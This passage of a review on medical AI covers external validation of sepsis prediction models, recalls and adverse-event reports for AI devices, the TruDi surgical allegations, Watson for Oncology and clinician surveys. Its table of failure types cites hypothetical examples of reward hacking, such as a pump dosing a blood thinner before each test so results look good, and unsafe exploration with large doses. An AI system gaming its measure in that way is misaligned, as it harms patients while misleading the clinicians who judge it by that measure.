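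Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They pooled prospective studies of melanoma and found that AI systems performed about as well as dermatologists. They cautioned that many of the studies were at risk of bias, and called for tests on unselected patients. The two results may be compatible if the pooled studies had easier cases or less expert dermatologists. Both are overall comparisons, though, so a clinic would still need results by diagnosis and skin tone to know which of its patients the model is likely to miss.

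## Sepsis prediction in hospital use

Hundreds of American hospitals use sepsis models on current patients, whereas researchers ran most of the models described so far only on stored images and records. Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Prompt antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but doctors miss cases because the early symptoms are vague, so a reliable automatic warning would be useful.

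The most closely studied of these models is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, whose electronic records cover 54% of American patients, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). Its reported AUROCs range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.94. Part of that range reflects a better second version, but much of it depends on how researchers defined sepsis and which patients and hours of their stay they counted.

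### From a patient's record to an alert

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, the kind of readable model that the Pittsburgh researchers preferred for pneumonia. Every 15 or 20 minutes it calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the latest data in a patient's record, including antibiotics. Each hospital sets its own threshold. Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When a patient's score reaches the threshold, an alert in the record prompts staff to consider treating sepsis. Many hospitals then mute further alerts for that patient for a while.

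Epic built the model on data from three health care organisations that it did not name. It reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in a document that only people at customer institutions can open, as the references in Patel, Crusco and colleagues' *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) show. When researchers at Michigan tested the model, they knew of no published independent validation, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, so hospitals deciding whether to adopt it had only Epic's figures. A hospital could run the model and compare the scores with its own patients' outcomes, but that takes skilled analysts, and many hospitals skip it.

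Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, argued that Epic's models needed more scrutiny because the company both develops models and controls the "walled-garden app store" for them (Healthcare Innovation, 2021).

### The first independent test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan's hospital, who had 38,455 stays between them. The AUROC was 0.63, far below Epic's range. Their figures give this table for the hospital's threshold of 6, counting each stay once:

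| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases. A patient with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis, against 6.6% for the average patient, so staff would have to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one case. Most of the 843 correct alerts would have changed little, because doctors gave those patients antibiotics in good time. Only 183 alerts, about one in 38 of all alerts, were for septic patients whose antibiotics were late.

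Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers had skipped the "validation, analysis, and tuning" that hospitals need to do before deploying the model. This is a weak response to the AUROC result, because the first version's weights were fixed and a hospital could tune little except the threshold, which does not affect the AUROC.

In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a university news article, Singh gives Epic a better defence, saying that its analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic counted stays that hospitals billed as sepsis and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Cull and colleagues, who also relied on diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Epic's figure may well be accurate for sepsis as Epic defined it, but predicting when doctors will recognise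 sepsis is of limited help to those who have not yet done so.

### Predicting from clinicians' own actions

A doctor who finds a patient feverish and confused may suspect sepsis and order a blood culture and antibiotics. Both orders go into the electronic record. Patients with such orders often turn out to have sepsis, so a model that uses them raises the patient's score at the next update. The doctor then gets an alert that is correct but adds nothing, because they already suspect sepsis and are treating the patient for it.

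Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this problem from ordinary data leakage, in which a model gets information that did not yet exist at the time of the prediction. Here the order was already in the record, so a check for leakage would not detect the problem. External validation might not either, because doctors at other hospitals also order cultures when they suspect sepsis. Clinicians' activity can be very informative by itself. The paper cites work on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models given only administrative data and records of staff activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, performed almost as well as published models that used full records.

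Kamran and colleagues tested the first Epic model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the model's highest score in each stay and varied how late a score could count.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
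| Until the criteria or the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate blood test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The last row is therefore close to the situation in which a hospital most needs a warning, and the model was useless there. Stopping at the blood culture order alone reduced the AUROC to 0.53, while stopping at the fluids order hardly changed it.

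The model's use of clinicians' orders may not explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because there is also less data early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, so more than half of the Epic model's drop of 0.15 might have happened even without using orders. The orders probably explain much of the rest, although the two models differed in other ways too. Neither model could identify patients with sepsis before clinicians had started to act.

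### Differences between hospitals

The first version's performance also varied widely between hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study by Lyons and colleagues of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common, and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from very sick patients' other problems, and that the model might be most useful at hospitals with less serious cases. This is awkward because a higher rate of sepsis should otherwise make alerts more reliable.

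Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital. At the two where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56. At the two with the lowest sepsis rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, both AUROCs were 0.72. The hospitals in between do not fit this pattern well. One with a rate of 8.2% reached 0.70, while one with 6.5% reached only 0.60. Most of the relationship between AUROC and sepsis rate therefore comes from the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs.

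Patel and colleagues' meta-analysis covered 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, including those for readmission and missed appointments. For the sepsis model, the pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), with the whole interval below Epic's range. This estimate comes from only three studies. Two used overlapping periods at the same Michigan hospital, and the third covered the nine hospitals described above. Individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the average is a poor guide to the model's performance at any particular hospital.

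An Epic spokesperson replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies concerned first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. The sepsis result did concern the first version, but more than 100 organisations still used that version in August 2025, according to Epic's own count, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

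### The second version

Epic released the second version in 2022. It is a set of boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects errors left by the ones before it. It uses 66 features of the patient's record, and nobody could work through it by hand. A hospital can retrain it on local patients, and Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters to do so.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the updated model after four health systems had adapted and started using it. They covered 227,091 encounters and compared sites at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

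| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Septic patients excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

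The old model was still running in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. The old version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The new version was better at every site and every threshold. It also performed much better than the old version when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians' first relevant order, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90. This is good evidence that the new version's predictions don't just reflect what clinicians already suspect.

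A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. The model is also unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of the septic patients (last row of the table). If we count them as missed, the share of cases caught at Michigan's 60% threshold falls to about 42%.

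The AUROCs are also higher because they include many patients who were never very ill, who are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained second version on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing staff the scores. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department. Among those admitted from there, the AUROC was 0.75. Case mix may also help explain why the AUROCs were highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where the typical visit lasted about five hours.

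### What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same encounters. They found 5,832 cases under one definition, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under the third, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A vendor could therefore change the AUROC it reports considerably by choosing a different definition, without changing the model.

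The figure of 0.89 is based on the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic also used to train the second version and Wong, Currey and colleagues used to test it. Sepsis-3 requires signs of organ damage, a culture and antibiotics. If a patient has sepsis and nobody treats it, the record contains no case, and a correct alert counts as a false alarm. When doctors see the alerts, a wrong alert can also count as correct, because it may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient count as a case. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the effect by hiding the scores.

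Hiding the model's scores from doctors does not establish whether it identifies sepsis before they do. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before treatment, but their AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Precision also rose, so the restriction may have changed which patients they were comparing, which makes the drop hard to interpret.

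The hours of warning in the table are also less impressive if doctors would act well before the official onset. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports that 153 clinicians, shown descriptions drawn from eight real cases, would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Clinicians may spot sepsis sooner when reading a case than on a busy ward, but a median warning of 1.9 hours, as at Emory, might often come after a good doctor had already decided to treat.

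### Alert burden

Even a good sepsis model raises many false alarms, because few patients have sepsis at any moment. At one balanced threshold, Dutta and colleagues' model would have flagged 21% of encounters, and 11% of those flagged had sepsis. At Michigan in 2021, the first version flagged 18%, and 12% of those had sepsis, so staff would have noticed little difference in how often an alert was right. But the new model caught 82% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% for the first version, in a population where sepsis was less than half as common.

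These figures count each patient once, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared counting by patient with counting by prediction on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using the second version of the software without local training. Counting by patient, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. The AUROC was 0.62 on this measure, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

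Counting by patient makes the model look better partly because it ignores false alarms that came long before a septic patient became ill. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave within hours, so they had little time to trigger an alert. Still, 0.62 is unusually low. Wong, Currey and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 when they judged individual scores by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. The gap may be partly due to the lack of local training, and partly to the hour-by-hour method, which compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. But the alert counts from Wong, Currey and colleagues are no better, as staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours.

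Muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first reduces interruptions, but Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms silence later alerts that would have been correct.

There is little evidence that the alerts help patients. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the first version did not speed up antibiotics. Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alert came into use, but Dutta and colleagues point out that this before-and-after study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alert led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would fall even if the alert saved no lives. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that the second version is more accurate than older rules, such as one that counts how many of temperature,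 pulse, breathing and white blood cell count are abnormal. They did not study whether patients did better, which is a question for randomised trials.

### Sepsis Watch

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University in North Carolina, generalised better than the first Epic model. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements in sequence, and Duke has used it in routine care since November 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model*, tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio. Its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. The model was trained on data from 2014 and 2015, whereas the Ohio visits took place in 2020 and 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

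This is strong evidence that an opaque model need not fail at a new hospital. The alerts were not much more reliable than Epic's, though. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, a preprint of the study, the positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity was 16% to 24%, compared with 13% to 26% for the second Epic version. The preprint's workload estimates are hard to reconcile. When about 20% of alerts were right, the largest department would have had 7 alerts a day according to one passage and 29 according to another.

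The test also did not resolve the problem that Kamran and colleagues had exposed. The definition of sepsis required a blood culture order, the inputs included medication, and the researchers did not report results from before clinicians' first orders. Several of the researchers worked at Duke. They ran the model on past records, so nobody in Ohio acted on its alerts. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that a model's alerts in daily use can also lead staff to treat patients who never develop sepsis, and that those actions then enter the data developers would use to retrain it.

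### Secrecy and opacity

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which often appears in arguments about black boxes, was technically one of the easiest models to read. If Epic had published its weights, a doctor could have seen that antibiotics were among the inputs and asked what use a warning would be after somebody had prescribed them. Epic kept the weights secret for commercial reasons. Publishing the second version's trees or Sepsis Watch's connection strengths would let outsiders run those models, but the models would still be too hard to read.

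The readable model also performed worst of the three. Epic changed the label, the training data and the type of model together, so the comparison doesn't show that opacity improves performance. The case suggests, though, that hospitals gain little from a readable model if nobody outside the company is allowed to read it.

None of the evaluations required knowing how a model worked internally. Wong, Otles and colleagues needed only the scores and the patients' records to find that 88% of alerts were false. Any hospital with the software and enough analysts could have done the same. To explain the poor results, however, researchers had to know the model's inputs and what Epic had trained it to predict.

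## Incident reports, recalls and catastrophic failures

A failure is catastrophic, rather than ordinary, if it kills or seriously injures patients, repeats at many hospitals because they all use the same model, and leaves no visible sign that anything is wrong. The first Epic sepsis model did not meet the last condition, because staff could see that most of its alerts were wrong. The Pittsburgh pneumonia network could have failed catastrophically, but its developers found the problem before anyone used it on patients.

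Published studies of recalls and incident reports describe many malfunctions and some injuries, but none shows a hidden model error seriously harming patients across many hospitals. This is only mildly reassuring, because the reporting system is bad at detecting such failures.

### The same error rate at one hospital and at 300

Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients a year with a certain kind of brain bleed and misses four of them. Three hundred such doctors would miss 1,200 a year between them. A model with the same 4% miss rate, used at 300 hospitals with 100 such patients each, would also miss 1,200. That total sounds much worse than one doctor's four because it covers 300 times as many patients.

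The model is more dangerous because it repeats the same mistakes. If doctors' mistakes were independent, a second doctor would catch 96% of the 1,200 bleeds the first one missed, leaving 48. Two real doctors would miss more than that, because some bleeds are hard for anyone to see, but running the same model twice would still leave all 1,200. The model might also miss bleeds mostly in one kind of patient, such as people with a metal clip from earlier surgery, and going to a different hospital would not help them.

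If a faulty software update raised the miss rate to 20%, missed bleeds across the 300 hospitals would rise from 100 a month to 500. But each hospital has only about eight of these patients a month, so its count would rise from one miss a quarter to five a quarter, which a busy department might put down to bad luck. Someone with the figures from all 300 hospitals would notice quickly and could fix the problem everywhere with one more update.

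### Types of failure

Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, list eleven ways in which medical AI can fail:

| Failure | Meaning | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Patients or data in use differ from the training data | A kidney-injury model raises more false alarms as the condition becomes rarer |
| Insensitivity to impact | The model ignores how much harm each kind of error does | A skin model gains accuracy on harmless moles but occasionally misses a cancer |
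| Black-box decision-making | People can judge outputs only by what happens later | A flaw in an X-ray model's training data becomes apparent only after long use |
| Unsafe failure mode | The model answers despite low confidence or too little information | A model predicts a low risk of disease when important test results are missing |
| Automation complacency | Staff give the output more weight than it deserves | A busy doctor stops considering alternatives once a usually reliable model agrees |
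| Reinforcement of outmoded practice | A model trained on old records cannot adapt to a sudden change | A manufacturer withdraws a drug, and the model has no data on the alternative |
| Self-fulfilling prediction | Acting on the prediction helps make it come true | Patients with a poor predicted prognosis get palliative care instead of treatment that might cure them |
| Negative side effects | The system meets a narrow goal and does damage elsewhere | A ventilator keeps oxygen levels up but injures the lungs over time |
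| Reward hacking | The system satisfies the measure but not its purpose | A pump gives a blood thinner just before each blood test, so only the test result looks good |
| Unsafe exploration | A system that is still learning tries dangerous actions | The same pump experiments with very large doses |
| Unscalable oversight | The system needs more supervision than people can provide | An insulin pump requires the patient to record everything they eat |

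The last four apply mainly to systems that act on their own and keep learning. Challen and colleagues described them as theoretical in medicine. Most of the other examples are also hypothetical, but the one about kidney injury comes from a study of real records.

Opacity is one item on the list, and it makes several of the others harder to notice. Challen and colleagues are particularly concerned about combinations of these problems. For example, a usually reliable model is used on a patient unlike any in its training data and predicts a low risk of cancer with high confidence. The doctor, who has learned to trust the model and is short of time, does not investigate further.

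One recommendation is that a model refuse to answer when its confidence is low or the patient differs too much from those in its training data. This would prevent some errors, but a model that relies on a shortcut can still be very confident. A COVID-19 network that responded to markers on X-rays was almost certain that one patient did not have the disease, until researchers swapped the marker. A rule based on the model's confidence would have allowed the first answer.

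### Recalls

In the United States, a recall is a company's removal or correction of a product that breaks Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. The correction can be a software fix. A company can recall a product even if it has not hurt anyone.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls in the FDA's records for 950 AI-enabled devices. The recalls involved only 60 of the devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. This does not mean that companies recall AI devices twice as often as other devices, because the comparison covers only how soon the recalls came.

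Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This suggests that testing devices on patients or patient data before sale prevents problems, but the effect looks smaller in a newer study. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. Products that combined software with hardware also had a higher recall rate than software sold alone (12.1% against 2.1%). After adjusting for this and other differences, the study estimated that a typical combined device had a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.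 Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for whether the product included hardware.

Neither study shows how often the trained model was at fault. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) looked at the root causes given, mainly by manufacturers, for 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 68 of them (42%), and companies were still investigating another 37 (23%). "Software design" could mean that a network had learned a shortcut or that a programmer had made a mistake in the code that displays the results. There is no separate category for training data or the model itself.

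Ren and colleagues' data do not really support their conclusion that problems with how people used the devices triggered recalls most often. Twelve of the recalled devices had at least one usage problem on record, compared with eleven for software and ten for incorrect output, but a company may have recalled its device for an unrelated reason. In Chen and colleagues' data, use error was the stated cause of only two of the 162 recalls.

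### Adverse-event reports

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must also tell the FDA about certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. Doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 of these reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI-enabled devices. Of these, 857 were reports of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and two of deaths.

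Both deaths involved users of the same blood glucose monitor. In each case a relative had told the company about the death, and the report either said the death was unrelated to the device or gave no indication that the device was involved. One of the injury reports concerned a patient whose heart scan analysis had wrongly come back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company investigated and blamed the error on a human analyst, not the software.

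Two products, the glucose monitor and a machine that identifies microbes, account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). Babic and colleagues' claim that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports can't be right, because the four largest product categories in their table add up to only 82%. They warn against concluding that the two products are unsafe, since the makers may be more diligent about reporting.

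Other researchers get different totals from the same database. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 adverse events for 691 devices, including 30 injuries and one death. Only 36 of the devices had any reports.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an earlier set of 266 reports, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses, such as a user noticing a miscalculated insulin dose in time. About two-thirds described only hazards that might have hurt someone in other circumstances. Much of the actual harm had little to do with prediction. In more than half of the harm reports, patients had extra X-rays, often because a scan had failed partway through, and in three a moving part of a mammography machine hit the patient. One person delayed getting help for a heart attack because a home heart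 monitor had shown a normal rhythm. The monitor could not detect heart attacks, and the rhythm may well have been normal, so the patient could have come to harm even though the algorithm was correct.

### Sinus surgery and the 2026 Reuters investigation

The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the system would use machine learning. Reuters investigated what happened after the announcement, and Tuoi Tre News republished its report as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

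The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in its first three years or so on the market, before the change, and one of them involved an injury. After the change it received at least 100, which described injuries to at least ten patients between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

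Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One also claims that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims, and both cases were still open when it published its report.

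The rise from fewer than three reports a year to about 25 justifies an investigation, but it doesn't show that the AI caused the injuries. Reuters gives no figures for how many operations used TruDi before and after the change, and a more widely used version would lead to more reports even if it were no more dangerous. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and works out a path between two points chosen by the surgeon. The injury reports mostly concern the location of the instruments, which could depend on a different part of the system. One surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations that led to strokes, so the surgeon's technique is another possible explanation. Investigators would need the system's logs and the surgical records to distinguish between these explanations, and a court order keeps some of the evidence private.

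Tuoi Tre News also describes two less serious cases. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's implanted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed one event, without harming any patient, and that problems with displaying data explained some of the others. It declined to explain every incident fully. The miss that Medtronic admitted is the closest the article comes to a confirmed algorithm error. The other case is a report that Sonio Detect, which analyses fetal ultrasound images, mislabelled body parts. The report mentions no injury, and the software's owner, Samsung Medison, says it does not indicate a safety issue.

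### Watson for Oncology

In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. In one example, the system suggested that a lung cancer patient with severe bleeding receive a drug that can cause serious bleeding. According to the documents, the problem was partly that Watson had been trained on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre that helped train Watson, said it believed the bleeding example came from testing and not from a patient's care.

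The documents are therefore good evidence that the system gave dangerous advice, but not that it harmed anyone. An oncologist could also have recognised the bleeding example as a mistake, because Watson named a treatment whose risks are well known. A doctor would find it much harder to spot a mistake in a risk score of 3%. Watson's uneven record in New York and Copenhagen, which Durán and Jongsma pointed out, is a separate problem. Some of that difference could reflect local treatment habits, since a recommendation can be reasonable even if doctors in another country would choose differently.

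### Why incident data undercount and mislead

Many incidents never reach the FDA. Staff may not connect an injury with a device, may not know how to report it, or may work where such reports are unusual, according to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a 2024 plan for a systematic review. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by a consultancy that offers help with reporting, identified 244 stand-alone AI products, most for reading scans, in categories with no adverse-event reports or recalls. Every such product makes mistakes, so the most likely explanation is that nobody reports them. The count of zero may not be exact, though, because Babic and colleagues found two reports, one about an injury, in the largest of these categories, software that prioritises scans for radiologists.

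It is often unclear whether a wrong prediction counts as a malfunction, because even a well-calibrated model will sometimes predict a high risk of illness for a healthy patient. Babic and colleagues imagine a model that predicts an 80% risk for each of 100 patients when only 30 of them are ill. The model is badly calibrated, but nobody could tell from a single patient's case, and the FDA collects reports one case at a time.

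The failures in earlier sections came to light differently. Researchers compared the scores from Epic's first sepsis model with thousands of patient records and found the cases it had missed. The algorithm that used medical costs as a stand-in for illness came closer to the catastrophic pattern, because many health systems used tools of its kind and nothing looked wrong. It had not malfunctioned either. Nobody has measured how much the patients it passed over suffered as a result.

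Even when someone files a report, it rarely identifies the algorithm's part in what happened. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports about AI-enabled devices filed between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Some of the rest may also involve the algorithm, because a nurse who sees a wrong reading can't tell whether it came from a sensor or a neural network. In Babic and colleagues' sample, none of the reports gave the location of the event and 32% had no date. Without these details, an investigator can't check whether a model fails mainly at certain hospitals or began to fail after an update.

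The number of reports is also a poor measure of risk unless we know how often people use the device. Fifty reports from a million uses is one in 20,000, while five reports from 10,000 uses is one in 2,000, so the product with fewer reports could be ten times as risky. Companies that look hard for their own mistakes will also seem worse because they report more of them. Hardian Health notes that the maker of one radiotherapy planning system reported small issues more than 90 times, none of which led to a recall.

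Researchers can calculate a rate if they review every case in a defined period, whether or not anyone complained. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a review of 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model. Reviewers judged the model's advice actively harmful in 115 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. They also found that the model had fully removed an existing risk in 118 consultations. A later trial with 9,691 patients reported no serious adverse events related to the model, so the rate of injury was evidently much lower than the 7.8% rate of harmful advice.

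## Surveys and interviews of clinicians

Most American doctors now use AI in some form at work, but many do not trust it, partly because the models are opaque. Doctors also worry that a tool is inaccurate, that they will be blamed for its mistakes, or that it will add to their work. Answers to a survey question about "transparency" or "trust" can reflect any of these concerns.

Early surveys mostly covered a few specialties. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* (Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 survey of 791 psychiatrists in 22 countries. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2020 paper in which computer scientists generally expected AI to reach radiology sooner, and to change it more, than radiologists did. Both 2020 papers were about the future of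 a specialty, whereas newer surveys can cover tools that doctors already have.

### Use without trust

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reported that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. In the full results, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% said they had at least one of 17 listed uses in their practice. The 81% also includes another 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered.

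Physicians mostly use AI for tasks that have little to do with the diagnostic and predictive models usually called black boxes in medicine. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, reported by 13% of physicians in 2024 and 39% in 2026. The share using AI to assist with diagnosis rose only from 12% to 17%.

Verasight's slightly earlier *Physicians Survey*, a poll of 839 US physicians in July and August 2025, found much less use, with 54% saying they did not use AI in their practice. Some of the difference may be real growth over six months, but the wording probably matters too. Verasight asked about "any form of artificial intelligence" and offered five broad categories. A doctor who reads AI summaries of new papers might not think of that as using AI in the practice, but would recognise it on the AMA's longer list.

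epocrates' *Survey* (2026), an article by a medical reference company, reported in April 2026 that about 7 in 10 of 519 clinicians used AI at work. Lack of trust was a problem for 82% of all respondents and 89% of the AI users. If both figures are right, only about two-thirds of the non-users mentioned it, so the people who had tried AI were more likely to complain. They described invented facts, inconsistent performance and errors in documentation.

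The article doesn't give the wording of the questions or explain how the company found its respondents. A clinician who cites lack of trust might personally distrust the output, or might think that distrust is holding the profession back. The article states that trust has eroded but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

Clinicians can rationally use a tool they distrust as long as they can check its work. Among epocrates' AI users, 57% used it for documentation and 44% for clinical decision support. A Stanford paediatrician quoted in the article reviews everything her AI notetaker writes, much as she would a trainee's notes. She can tell when a note is wrong because she was in the room with the patient. She could not check a black-box model's estimate of the same patient's risk in that way.

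### Five different objections

Clinicians who object to a "black box" may have quite different problems in mind, and explaining the model could leave most of them unsolved.

| Objection | What a doctor might say | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown reasoning | I can't tell why it flagged this patient | An interpretable model or a faithful explanation |
| Unproven accuracy | Nobody has shown that it works here | External validation and tests on local patients |
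| Liability | I will be blamed if it is wrong | Clear law, contracts and insurance |
| Loss of control | I have to follow it or justify myself | Freedom to overrule it and a say in what the hospital buys |
| Workload | It is one more thing to click through | Fewer alerts and software that fits the job |

Publishing the weights of Epic's first sepsis model, for example, would not have made its alerts more accurate or less frequent.

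Ratnaparkhi and colleagues surveyed 941 physicians at American teaching hospitals between January and November 2023. Of these, 795 could not use AI at work or did not know whether they could, and 144 of the 795 (18%) said they would not use it even if allowed. Among those 144, 58% cited poor understanding of AI and 56% cited distrust of its accuracy, so each reason came from only about a tenth of the 795. The researchers treat the first answer as partly a case for explainable AI. But a doctor who doesn't understand AI may simply need a course, and could give that answer without having thought about how any particular model works.

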